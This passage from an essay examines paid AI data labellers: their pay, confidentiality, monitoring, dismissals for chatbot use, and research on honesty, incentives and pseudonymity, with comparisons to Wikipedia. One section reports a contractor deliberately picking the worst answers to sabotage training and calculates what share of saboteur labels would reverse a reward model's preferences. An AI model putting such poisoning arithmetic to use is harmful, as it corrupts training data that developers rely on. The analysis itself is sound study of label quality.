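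Pay varies widely. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more for specialists, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes contractors who earn $1,000 an hour. But the median was $15 an hour among the 160 US data workers surveyed for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. That sample may lean towards workers with complaints, because AWU-CWA is a union for people who work for Google's parent company and its suppliers.

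The median working week in that survey was 29 paid hours, but two-thirds of the workers also spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who waited eight unpaid hours on top of the median week would earn less than $12 an hour, counting the wait. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, reports that labellers at Outlier were also mostly unpaid for the hours they spent in training and meetings.

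Labellers often don't know whom they are working for. On 30 November 2026, in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer John Horgan published a recruiting email from Mercor that offered work for "the research teams behind leading AI models" without naming them. Managers on the projects Dzieza describes referred only to "the client", and workers who found out who it was could not tell even their colleagues. Some were so afraid of breaking their confidentiality agreements that they used substitutes for the projects' codenames in public forums, such as "Poe" for "Raven".

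This secrecy also weakens labellers' bargaining position. An experienced Wikipedia editor can point to years of public contributions, but a labeller who has done excellent work can't describe it in any detail to the next firm, and so has little more than a CV to show.

Projects can end without warning. One of Dzieza's interviewees, whom he calls Katya, signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. In November 2025 the firm ended another project, on which about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour. Wilkins also reports in *Short Changed* that Mercor scrapped thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower pay. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or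 end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

Some of this instability comes from the way AI companies buy data. A company finds that its model is weak at chemistry, say, and orders a batch of chemistry examples. Work then stops while the company trains on the batch and sees whether it helped. Next time it may want only organic chemists, or biologists, or it may not order more data at all. A more considerate data firm would still have trouble keeping the same group of labellers for long.

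### How firms check the work

Quality control starts with written instructions. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked guides for a project in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. Contractors pick a task from a dashboard, read the user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation, and summarise what the user seems to want. They then rate and critique several possible replies. A good reply should be helpful, accurate and written in a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. OpenAI also wants the replies to be less flattering.

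Contractors therefore have to decide where warmth turns into flattery, much as Wikipedia editors have to decide what counts as neutral in a sentence about homeopathy. Labellers can't argue about such cases in public as editors do. One good reason is that a public history of these ratings could expose users, since OpenAI removes usernames and tries to filter out personal information but admits that sensitive details can get through.

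Firms can also mix in test items, which are tasks whose correct answer they already know. A labeller who clicks at random between two answers has a 50% chance of passing each item, and only about a 3% chance of passing five in a row. Test items work well for questions of fact. On a question such as whether a reply is appropriately warm, the "correct" answer is the one the firm's staff or client preferred, so a labeller can fail by disagreeing with them.

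Other checks include software that tracks labellers' time, scores for how often they agree with each other, and reviewers, who are often labellers themselves. At Mercor, a program called Insightful recorded what people did on their computers, and the firm could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. Some of Dzieza's interviewees switched it off and worked unpaid to appear to meet their targets, so the firm's records understated how long careful work takes. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, more than half of the workers who had a time estimate for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

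The final step is removal, often without explanation. On DataAnnotation, which belongs to Surge AI, labellers may learn they have lost their job only when they log in and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death". One man who had been training voice models found that the support button no longer worked, and he never learned what, if anything, he had done wrong.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) makes the usual argument for close monitoring. It assumes, rather than finds, that labellers don't mean to do bad work but will give random answers to save effort if nobody monitors them. Many Wikipedia editors, however, check sources without being asked. The paper also points out that developers train a model on many labellers' work at once and then judge it on dozens of measures. This makes a careless labeller's effect hard to find in the finished model, which gives firms a reason to check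 the labels directly.

### Why agreement isn't honesty

Agreement among labellers is the easiest thing to check. OpenAI's agreement rate was 76% and Anthropic's was 63%, probably in part because the companies hired differently. Lodoen and Orchard explain that OpenAI screened for agreement, whereas Anthropic looked for good writers, expecting them to have better judgment.

To see what these rates can tell us, suppose that one of two answers really is better, and that each labeller picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two labellers agree if they are both right or both wrong:

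agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 76% then implies that each labeller is right about 86% of the time, and a rate of 63% implies about 75%. But the equation has a second solution in each case. Labellers who were right only 14% of the time would also agree 76% of the time, because they would usually make the same mistake. The agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to distinguish good judges from people who reliably prefer the worse answer.

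Labellers' mistakes are also not really independent. If most labellers find a confident tone convincing, they will agree on confident answers whether or not the answers are true. A labeller who spends ten minutes checking such an answer and finds that it is false will then get a lower score for disagreeing with the majority.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. If careful labellers agree 76% of the time and a fifth of the workforce clicks at random, overall agreement falls to about 67%. Harder questions could cause the same fall even if every labeller were careful. One remedy is to compare labellers with experts instead of with each other. Lodoen and Orchard mention a project by Jacob Menick and colleagues that relied on a "super group" of labellers who had shown high agreement with experts. Like Wikipedia's verifiability policy, this avoids settling questions by majority vote, but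 it works only if the experts are right.

### Dismissals for using AI

Labellers' judgments are worth buying only if they are the labellers' own. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that firms had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for having a chatbot do their work. He obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that using AI was "pretty much the one thing" that would get someone removed at once, and that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

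Most of the people who catch labellers using AI are other contractors. These reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and work submitted suspiciously fast. They may not use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or any other AI tool, including Grammarly and machine translation. They should judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue. They must not tell a labeller why they suspect AI, because it is "easier for them to hide if they know what you look for".

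Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, published their list of signs of AI text. The case for secrecy is stronger at a data firm, where a labeller can earn money by disguising AI text and nobody outside the firm can help to spot it. But when the signs are secret, a wrongly accused labeller doesn't know what to rebut. The one termination letter that Cox describes cited a problem with the "authenticity" of the contractor's work. That contractor admitted using AI, saying "I just needed a little boost", but an innocent person might well have received the same letter.

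Time pressure may explain some of this. A retail expert told Dzieza that Mercor had cut the target time for a difficult task from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots for ideas. She then asked a third chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies and had felt guilty about doing the work at all. This person said they had sometimes chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst ones to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

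The doubt is reasonable when the better answer is obvious. Suppose honest labellers pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and saboteurs always pick the worse one. If saboteurs supply a tenth of the labels, the better answer still wins 72% of the comparisons. The gap between the answers' scores in the reward model shrinks from 1.39 to 0.94, but the better answer still scores higher. Saboteurs would have to supply more than 37% of the labels to reverse that. If honest labellers pick the better answer only 60% of the time, though, saboteurs could reverse the result with about 17% of the labels. The closest comparisons are the easiest to reverse, and they include some that matter most for honesty, such as a persuasive falsehood against a hedged truth.

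All of this evidence comes from a few anonymous people and some leaked documents. It shows that AI use, dismissals and at least some sabotage happen, but "tons" out of thousands is too vague to give a rate.

### How common is AI use?

Researchers have measured AI use only among other kinds of online workers, mainly people who take surveys and do small writing tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) published the first well-known estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognise AI text, they estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. Chatbots are especially good at summarising, so the rate could be lower for other work.

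More recent figures vary widely by recruitment platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 Americans to answer a survey about drones and recorded when they copied and pasted text. They flagged anyone who both copied questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted in at least as many answers as there were open questions, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of those who took the basic five-minute survey on Prolific, a marketplace that caters to academic researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

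Xu and Malkin accepted only people whose past work had an approval rate above 98%, so a good record on Mechanical Turk was evidently no protection. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or were the same person. These signs are only indirect, so nobody knows for certain who used AI.

The researchers also asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, and flagged none of them, compared with four in the earlier group. That difference could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting instead, but they estimated that at least 27.5% of people may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

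Some of the clues that OpenAI's reviewers look for worked poorly in this study. People suspected of using AI were slower than the others, not faster, although this difference too could be due to chance. Two researchers who judged the answers by eye passed 11 people whom the other signs had flagged and suspected 6 whom those signs had not. The suspected AI answers also resembled each other more than the human ones did. If the same is true of labellers' written ratings, using a chatbot could raise a labeller's agreement score.

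The more common AI use is among labellers, the more a firm should trust its reviewers' suspicions. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of those who use AI and wrongly suspects 5% of those who don't. If 8% of 1,000 labellers use AI, the reviewer will suspect 64 who do and 46 who don't, so about two in five of the suspects are innocent. If 84% use AI, only about one in a hundred is. No published figure shows which rate is closer to that on OpenAI's projects.

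Academics who hire online workers face the same problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers this way. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using AI, mostly from the style and speed of their answers. The share was higher among the most experienced researchers, which suggests that others had missed it. Of the 44, 17 had rejected the work and 17 had blocked workers, while 13 had done nothing. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to answer the survey, though nobody had asked them not to.

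### Do labellers have norms of their own?

In Slack channels linked to the OpenAI projects, people often post work and ask, "Is this AI?" One contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes. The channels resemble the noticeboards where Wikipedia editors ask for second opinions, and a norm may be starting to form there. People who post learn that their colleagues disapprove of AI use, which is one of the two expectations that Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires.

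In the other case, most people comply, and the channel may do harm. Someone who reads a long series of posts to which the answer is "yes" could conclude that everyone is cheating. The posts are a biased sample, since nobody asks about work that looks normal, but readers can't see the rest. On Wikipedia, an editor who finds a bad edit can also look through thousands of good ones. It is also hard to tell whether the people asking care about the standard or just want to do their reviewing job correctly. Only concern for the standard would survive if the firm stopped checking.

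A 2016 study by Ming Yin, Mary Gray and colleagues found that online workers are less isolated than they look. They asked more than 10,000 people on Mechanical Turk which other workers they communicated with. Most reported no contacts, but the rest formed a substantial network, much of it built around online forums that Amazon didn't run.

Paid data labellers have repeatedly organised to set standards, mostly for the people who hire them. Turkopticon, which Lilly Irani and Six Silberman launched in 2008, lets Mechanical Turk workers rate the people who post jobs, including on whether they reject work fairly. Workers also used a site called Dynamo, which Niloufar Salehi, Irani and colleagues described in 2015, to write guidelines for academics on matters such as fair pay. Either could have covered researchers who reject work because it sounds like AI. In Kenya, content moderators voted in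 2023 to form a union, and labellers there have since founded the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better conditions.

Mercor's labellers have done something similar on a smaller scale. When the firm's representatives deleted complaints from its official forum on Reddit, workers started two unofficial ones. But much of their contact with each other depends on the firm. After the Meta project restarted at lower pay, thousands of people joined its new Slack workspace and found that only two channels remained, the help room was gone, and they could no longer send each other private messages. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want labellers to be able to organise without fear of violating their confidentiality agreements.

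These efforts show that paid strangers can agree on standards and spread them, even against some resistance. But nearly all the standards concern fairness to workers, and none of these groups is known for expecting its members to check a claim before rewarding it. That may be because bad pay and unfair rejections hurt every worker directly, while a careless label mostly hurts someone else. Labellers also rarely see each other's labels, so they would struggle to enforce a norm of careful work even if they wanted one.

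Conditions differ between firms, and a small team inside an AI company may work quite differently from labellers at the large data firms. The usual contrast with Wikipedia, described below, applies to labellers at the large firms.

| | Wikipedia editor | Labeller at a data firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Mostly other editors, and any editor can propose a change | The AI company and the data firm |
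| Who sees the reasons for a sanction | Usually anyone, through edit summaries, warnings and the block log | Often only the firm; the labeller may get a brief letter or nothing |
| Appeal | A different administrator can review a block, and an elected committee hears the hardest cases | At best, a message to the firm's own staff |
| Contact with peers | Public talk pages, noticeboards and meetups | Channels that the firm can close, and unofficial forums where confidentiality limits what people can say |
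| Motive | Mostly interest in the subject, belief in the project and other editors' esteem | Mostly pay, though some enjoy the work |
| Cost of leaving | Standing and contacts built up over years, but usually no income | Income, but little reputation, since few people know what the labeller did |

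## Does payment weaken norms of honest work?

Most labellers work mainly for money, which may displace other reasons for working carefully. Suppose a volunteer checks sources because careful editors are supposed to. If someone starts paying for each check, the volunteer may come to see checking as a service to sell, and stop when the pay is too low. Economists and psychologists call this crowding out. VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* traces the idea to psychologists of the 1970s, who argued that people paid for an enjoyable task come to do it for the money, and so do it worse if the pay is poor.

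Norms may be especially vulnerable to payment because they depend on what people expect of each other. Even labellers who still want to be careful could stop trying if they believe the others do only what they are paid for.

### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children for no extra pay. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected ten or more minutes late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. After twelve weeks the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four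 weeks.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. In one, parents had seen the teacher's wait as a favour they didn't want to abuse, until the fine turned it into a service with a low price. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after the fine ended. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add that people who have begun to treat something as a commodity go on doing so.

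The other explanation doesn't depend on a norm. Parents hadn't known what would happen if they came late too often, and may have feared that the centre would expel their child. They inferred from the mild fine that nothing worse would happen, and still believed this after the centres cancelled the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini couldn't rule out either explanation.

A data firm might think of deducting a few cents for each careless label. If the norm account is right, labellers could take the deduction to mean that carelessness is acceptable at that price. This is less of a worry if the information account is right, because labellers already know that the firm can drop them without notice.

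Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, found some support for the norm account. They paid people for agreeing to do a task. Anyone who then failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Depending on the contract, the defaulter owed the partner nothing, a small charge, or a charge in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three cases, but charges made selfish people more reliable and public-spirited people less so. When the charge went to the experimenter instead of the partner, public-spirited people became more reliable, presumably because they could no longer think of it as compensating the person they had let down.

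People can also take payment as information about the task itself. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults. One in seven were willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine without payment but declined when asked to consider being paid. Thinking about the payment also made people less likely to consider the vaccine safe.

### When pay does no harm

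Very small payments seem to harm performance the most. In another experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini describe, everyone got 60 shekels for attempting 50 IQ questions, and some people were also promised 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those promised 0.1 shekels did worse than every other group, including those promised nothing extra.

*Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (Asulin, Heller and Munichor, 2024) reports the same pattern in a larger repeat of a related experiment, in which 245 pairs of high-school students collected for charity. Pairs who earned a 1% commission collected less than pairs who earned nothing. Pairs told that the work was important and promised public recognition collected more than either group, and more than pairs on a 10% commission. But people who collect for charity are partly showing that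 they will work for nothing, and even a small commission undermines that. Hardly anyone labels data for free, so there is little unpaid enthusiasm to lose. The risk for labellers is that some *forms* of pay discourage them from taking care beyond what the firm can check.

The general claim that pay spoils enjoyable work is also less well supported than its fame suggests. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and found that they typically omitted some measures of performance that might have shown the opposite. In their field experiment, they paid people for an interesting activity in one session and unexpectedly withdrew the pay in the next. The amount people produced, their speed and the number who quit fitted standard economic theory better than the theory that pay crowds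 out intrinsic motivation. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* likewise concludes that incentives often encourage public-spirited behaviour.

Esteves-Sorenson and Broce found tentative signs that people did lower-quality work when their pay fell short of what they expected. If that effect is real, the labellers whom Mercor invited back to the same job at $16 an hour instead of $21 may have become less careful, even if being paid had never harmed their work before.

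*Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) used a laboratory game that is closer to an ordinary job. An employer offers a wage and asks for a level of effort between 1 and 20. Each unit of effort earns the employer 35 points, and each unit after the first costs the worker 7, so a selfish worker on a fixed wage gives only 1. In some versions, the employer can add a fine or bonus of up to 80 points. With the full 80 points at stake, a selfish worker gains by providing as many as 12 units, which cost 77 points, but not 13, which cost 84.

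In the laboratory, many people on fixed wages gave more effort than self-interest required, especially if the wage was generous. This extra effort disappeared when a fine or bonus was large enough to enforce the effort requested. It also stayed lower after the fines and bonuses had ended, and the loss was greatest between partners who played together repeatedly. The main cause was that employers offered lower wages; workers remained almost as willing to repay a good wage with extra effort. If the same happens outside the laboratory, a data firm that relies on monitoring and deductions could lose its labellers' goodwill mostly because it also pays them less, which it could correct by raising their pay.

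### How honest are paid strangers?

Crowding out matters less if people paid by strangers are dishonest to begin with. Researchers usually measure dishonesty by asking people to roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they report. They can't tell whether any one person lied, but if a group reports high-paying numbers more often than chance would explain, some of its members probably lied.

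*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, people took only about 23% of the extra money they could have gained by lying. If the top payment is $1, a group that reports honestly would average 50 cents, and a group that always claims the top payment would average $1. Real groups averaged the equivalent of about 62 cents. Raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference. When people reported many coin flips, fewer than one in 20 claimed the winning side every time.

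Some of this restraint may be caution. *The truth about lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments that included other kinds of game, found that the size of the reward does affect dishonesty. This may be because, as *Incentives and cheating* suggests, people who roll a die doubt that the roll is really private and worry more about exposure as the reward grows. They have less reason to worry in games whose rules openly offer lying as an option.

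Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people tell the truth. Participants lied less when a computer made the draw and the researchers could look up the result. They lied more when the winning result was common, because claiming it aroused less suspicion. Raising its probability from 10% to 60% increased the share who lied by almost 30 percentage points. The researchers conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

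The researchers also changed participants' beliefs about how often others claimed the winning result by more than 20 percentage points, but participants' own reports hardly changed. On Bicchieri's definition, people who follow a norm should comply less when they think that others have stopped. Honesty in this experiment therefore looked more like a personal standard than a norm, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to govern honesty through norms. If the same is true of labellers, honest ones would stay honest even at a firm whose Slack channel makes cheating look universal. That may not follow, because the participants had only imagined what strangers might report, and hadn't watched colleagues get away with cheating for months.

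Of the people studied in this research, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk are the most like labellers. In *Honesty in an Online Labor Market* (2011), Siddharth Suri, Daniel Goldstein and Winter Mason had them roll a die and report the result for money. The average report was 3.91, compared with an expected 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone claimed the maximum. The workers therefore took about 16% of the extra money they could have gained by lying. When workers reported 30 rolls each, the average fell to 3.57.

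*Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* (Jacquemet, James and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that paid workers $1 to complete a survey, plus 10 cents for each head they reported in ten coin flips. The roughly 685 workers who had not first taken an oath reported an average of 6.33 heads. Honest reports would average about 5, so the excess was about 27% of what they could have gained by lying. About 18% claimed ten heads, which happens by chance about once in a thousand tries, and 42.6% answered in under 30 seconds, too fast to have flipped a coin ten times.

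The last figure matters most for labelling. A worker who reports five heads without flipping the coin gets no more money than an honest one would expect, and doesn't distort the average, but the report is worthless. The worker saves time, as does a labeller who clicks without reading, and an employer who looks only for suspiciously favourable answers will miss it. The figure may not apply to specialists on long projects, since the workers studied were doing a trivial task for very little pay.

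### What a higher rate buys

Paying more per label may not make labellers more careful. Suppose a labeller gets $1 for each pair of answers. Someone who spends six minutes reading each pair earns $10 an hour, while someone who glances at each pair for a minute earns $60. If the firm doubles the rate, they earn $20 and $120. The careful labeller is better off, but now gives up $100 an hour by being careful instead of $50.

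In experiments on Mechanical Turk, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that workers did more tasks when each one paid more, but didn't do them any better. Workers on higher rates also thought their work was worth more, so they may not have felt any better paid.

Paying for quality can do more. If the firm adds $1 for each right answer and subtracts $1 for each wrong one, a careful labeller who does ten pairs an hour and gets 90% right earns $8 an hour, while someone who clicks at random earns nothing on average, however fast. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in randomised experiments that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks. Bonuses help much more where extra effort improves the answer, as in proofreading, than where it makes little difference.

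A bonus also requires someone to know which answer is right, so, like test items, it suits questions of fact better than questions of tone. A firm therefore can't easily reward much of the work it wants from a careful labeller, although economists have designed payment schemes for questions with no known answer.

*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis covering 40 years, found that intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Intrinsic motivation was a weaker predictor when pay depended directly on performance. These are correlations, and people may enjoy a job because they are good at it, but the findings give a firm some reason to care whom it hires as well as what it pays.

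Hourly pay removes the main incentive to rush, since reading carefully no longer lowers a labeller's income. But a strict time target restores it. One Mercor expert was paid by the hour, but when the time target fell from eight hours to three and a half, the expert still had to choose between careful work and keeping the job.

### Paid for a task or paid for a result

A company that pays a publicist to write its Wikipedia article wants a flattering one, so the publicist is tempted to write dishonestly. Wikipedia has long experience with publicists, but a labeller's situation is different. A data firm normally pays a labeller the same whichever answer the labeller prefers, so the labeller is tempted to skip the work.

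Wiki-PR, a Texas company, sold businesses and individuals Wikipedia pages about themselves. Its writers used many accounts to pose as independent editors. Volunteers traced the accounts, and by October 2013 administrators had blocked more than 250 of them. Editors of the English Wikipedia banned the company, and the Wikimedia Foundation sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

In June 2014 the Foundation changed its terms of use to require anyone who receives or expects payment for a contribution to disclose who is paying, who the client is and any other relevant affiliation. They can do this on their user page, on the article's talk page or in the edit summary. The English edition's conflict-of-interest guideline also strongly discourages paid editors from changing the articles concerned. It asks them to propose changes on the talk page, where an unpaid editor decides whether to make them, and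 to submit new articles for review before publication.

This procedure doesn't require publicists to be impartial, because they can supply facts and sources but someone with no stake in the outcome decides what goes in. It does burden volunteers, who spend unpaid hours checking text that someone else was paid to write.

A year later, editors uncovered a second network, which they called Orangemoody after the first account they found. Its members looked for people and small businesses whose draft articles reviewers had rejected. Posing as experienced editors, they offered to get the drafts published for a fee, and later sometimes demanded monthly payments to protect the articles from deletion. In August 2015 administrators blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles. The edits they traced were made between April and August of that year, so all of these accounts were breaking a disclosure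 rule already in force.

Nobody knows how many paid editors follow Wikipedia's rules. Several large public relations agencies promised in 2014 to do so, and many paid editors disclose their clients, but those who don't are known only if they are caught. Editors who write well-sourced, restrained articles are the least likely to be caught, so the known cases probably make undisclosed paid editing look cruder than it is.

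The dice experiments also paid people according to the result they reported, and most lied less than they could have. Publicists may behave worse because of how clients choose them. Researchers accept whoever volunteers, while a client who wants a flattering article can keep looking until someone agrees to write it. People who answer surveys for a living select themselves in a similar way. Wessling, Huber and Netzer found that a large share of workers on Mechanical Turk falsely claimed an identity, possession or activity when doing so would qualify them for a paid study.

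Payment doesn't guarantee good work either. The translators OKA paid had no obvious reason to favour the subjects of their articles, but chatbot errors still reached Wikipedia.

Labellers, like publicists, can also end up being paid for a particular result. A firm does this in effect if it gives more work to labellers who agree with its reviewers, because a labeller who finds that the reviewers' preferred answer is false then loses money by reporting it. The firm may not intend this, and labellers who go along may not think they are being dishonest, since they are giving the client what it seems to want.

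### Paid work with strong norms

Magazines pay fact-checkers to find mistakes in articles the magazines want to publish, and companies pay the auditors who examine their accounts. Both occupations have strong norms of honesty, so payment alone doesn't prevent such norms from forming.

Auditors train for years, pass examinations and can lose their licence for misconduct, but most labellers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Auditors also sign their reports, so a bad one can hurt their prospects in later jobs. Labellers usually work under confidentiality agreements that keep future employers from seeing their work, whether good or bad.

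Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri learned from interviews, described by Microsoft Research, that online workers have some contact with each other and even share tasks. But labellers who help each other finish a task don't necessarily discuss what makes a good answer, whereas a junior fact-checker can ask an experienced one about a particular sentence and hear why it is unacceptable.

Fact-checkers can also hold up a paragraph until the writer produces a source, and auditors can refuse to approve accounts. Refusing is hard when the auditor could lose the client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services to it. Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading, even though its auditors were trained and licensed.

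Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a field experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the limit much less often, and the plants then polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the effect of the fee can't be separated from that of the checks. But the auditors came from the same profession as before, so better training or a stronger professional culture can't explain the improvement.

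A labeller who can't tell which of two answers is true, and has no way to say so, has to guess, and the reward model learns from the guess as if it were a judgment. A firm could let labellers mark a pair of answers as impossible to check in the time allowed, and pay them in full for doing so. This would be fairly cheap to add, since data firms already repeat some of their labellers' work and many pay by the hour. Some labellers would abuse the option to avoid work, but the firm could detect this by including pairs it knew to be easy to check.

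## Can norms survive anonymity and turnover?

Norms can evidently survive some kinds of anonymity and turnover, since Wikipedia's editors are mostly strangers with invented names, and most people who try editing soon stop. Labellers at data firms also mostly don't know each other, and many leave within months, whereas fact-checkers and auditors usually know who their colleagues are and work with them for years.

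### Unknown to whom?

Someone can be unknown to the public, to their peers or to the platform they work on. Many experienced Wikipedia editors keep their legal names from all three but use the same pseudonym for years, so other editors can learn that someone is, for example, careful with medical sources or quick to lose their temper. By contrast, a data firm has a labeller's contract, CV and every label they have submitted, while other labellers may see only a display name in a Slack channel.

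People follow a norm partly because they expect their peers to disapprove if they break it, so peers' opinions matter most. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that people care about esteem even when it attaches to a name that nobody can connect to them. Their examples include Nicolas Bourbaki, a pseudonym shared by a group of French mathematicians. The members gave up public credit, but they had the esteem of the others in the group, whose opinion they had reason to value more. Labellers under confidentiality agreements also get no public credit, but they could still care what their colleagues think if those colleagues could see their work.

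A pseudonym also protects its user's reputation if a venture fails. Walter Scott was already known as a poet when he published his first novel anonymously, so he could have given up novels without embarrassment if it had failed. The same protection helps people who behave badly, because they can abandon a name once it has a bad reputation. It is less useful to someone whose pseudonym has a good reputation, because abandoning the name means losing that reputation.

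It may not help much if only the platform knows who people are. A South Korean law required large websites to check the identities of people who posted, even if other readers saw only a pseudonym. The country's Constitutional Court struck it down in 2012, partly because there was no convincing evidence that malicious posts had become much rarer. A data firm has more power over a labeller than a website has over a commenter, but the firm can use that power only on conduct it can check.

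### The price of a free name

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much cooperation a community loses if its members can freely change names. In their model, many players meet in random pairs once per period and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each period, a share α of the players leaves for good and as many new players arrive, so a player stays for 1/α periods on average. Everyone can look up the past actions taken under each name.

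Suppose first that nobody can change names. The players can then cooperate with everyone, newcomers included, except those who broke this rule in the previous period. A player who cheats gets 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. In the next period, the new partner defects in response, which leaves the cheat 2 worse off. The cheat escapes this loss only by leaving first, which has probability α, so the expected loss is 2(1 − α). This is larger than the gain as long as α is below one half. Everyone then cooperates and gets an average of 1 per period, the highest average possible.

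If players can easily change names, a cheat can come back under a new one and be welcomed as a newcomer. The players could try to prevent this by threatening to defect forever if anyone defects once, but the threat is useless if people sometimes make mistakes. Among 1,000 players who each defect by accident 1% of the time, about ten will do so in every period.

Treating newcomers badly does work. Friedman and Resnick call this making them "pay their dues". Established players cooperate with each other but sometimes defect against newcomers, who still cooperate, so nobody wants to start again under a new name. In a milder real-life version, an eBay seller waits for a new buyer's cheque to clear but sends goods immediately to buyers with a good record.

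Let q be the probability that an established player takes dues from a newcomer. A cheat who comes back under a new name will meet an established player with probability 1 − α, and loses 2 if that player takes dues. With probability α the cheat meets another newcomer, and misses the chance to gain 1 by taking dues from them. Allowing for the chance that the cheat leaves first, the expected cost of cheating is

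(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = q(1 − α)(2 − α)

To cancel out the gain of 1 from cheating, q has to be 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)). In any period, a share 1 − α of the players are established, a share α of those meet a newcomer, and a share q of those defect. Multiplying the three gives α/(2 − α), the share of all players who defect. Each of these defections reduces what the pair earns together from 2 to 1, so the average payoff per player is

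V = 1 − α/(2 − α)

V is 0.974 if 5% of players leave each period and 0.889 if 20% leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that for α below 0.3, in a large population where mistakes are rare but do happen, no stable arrangement does appreciably better. Players can't tell an honest newcomer from a cheat with a new name, so they can't punish one without punishing the other.

The loss per newcomer hardly depends on turnover. Over a newcomer's whole stay it is 1/(2 − α), where α is the turnover rate, or 0.51 at 5% turnover and 0.56 at 20%. High turnover increases the total loss mainly because there are more newcomers.

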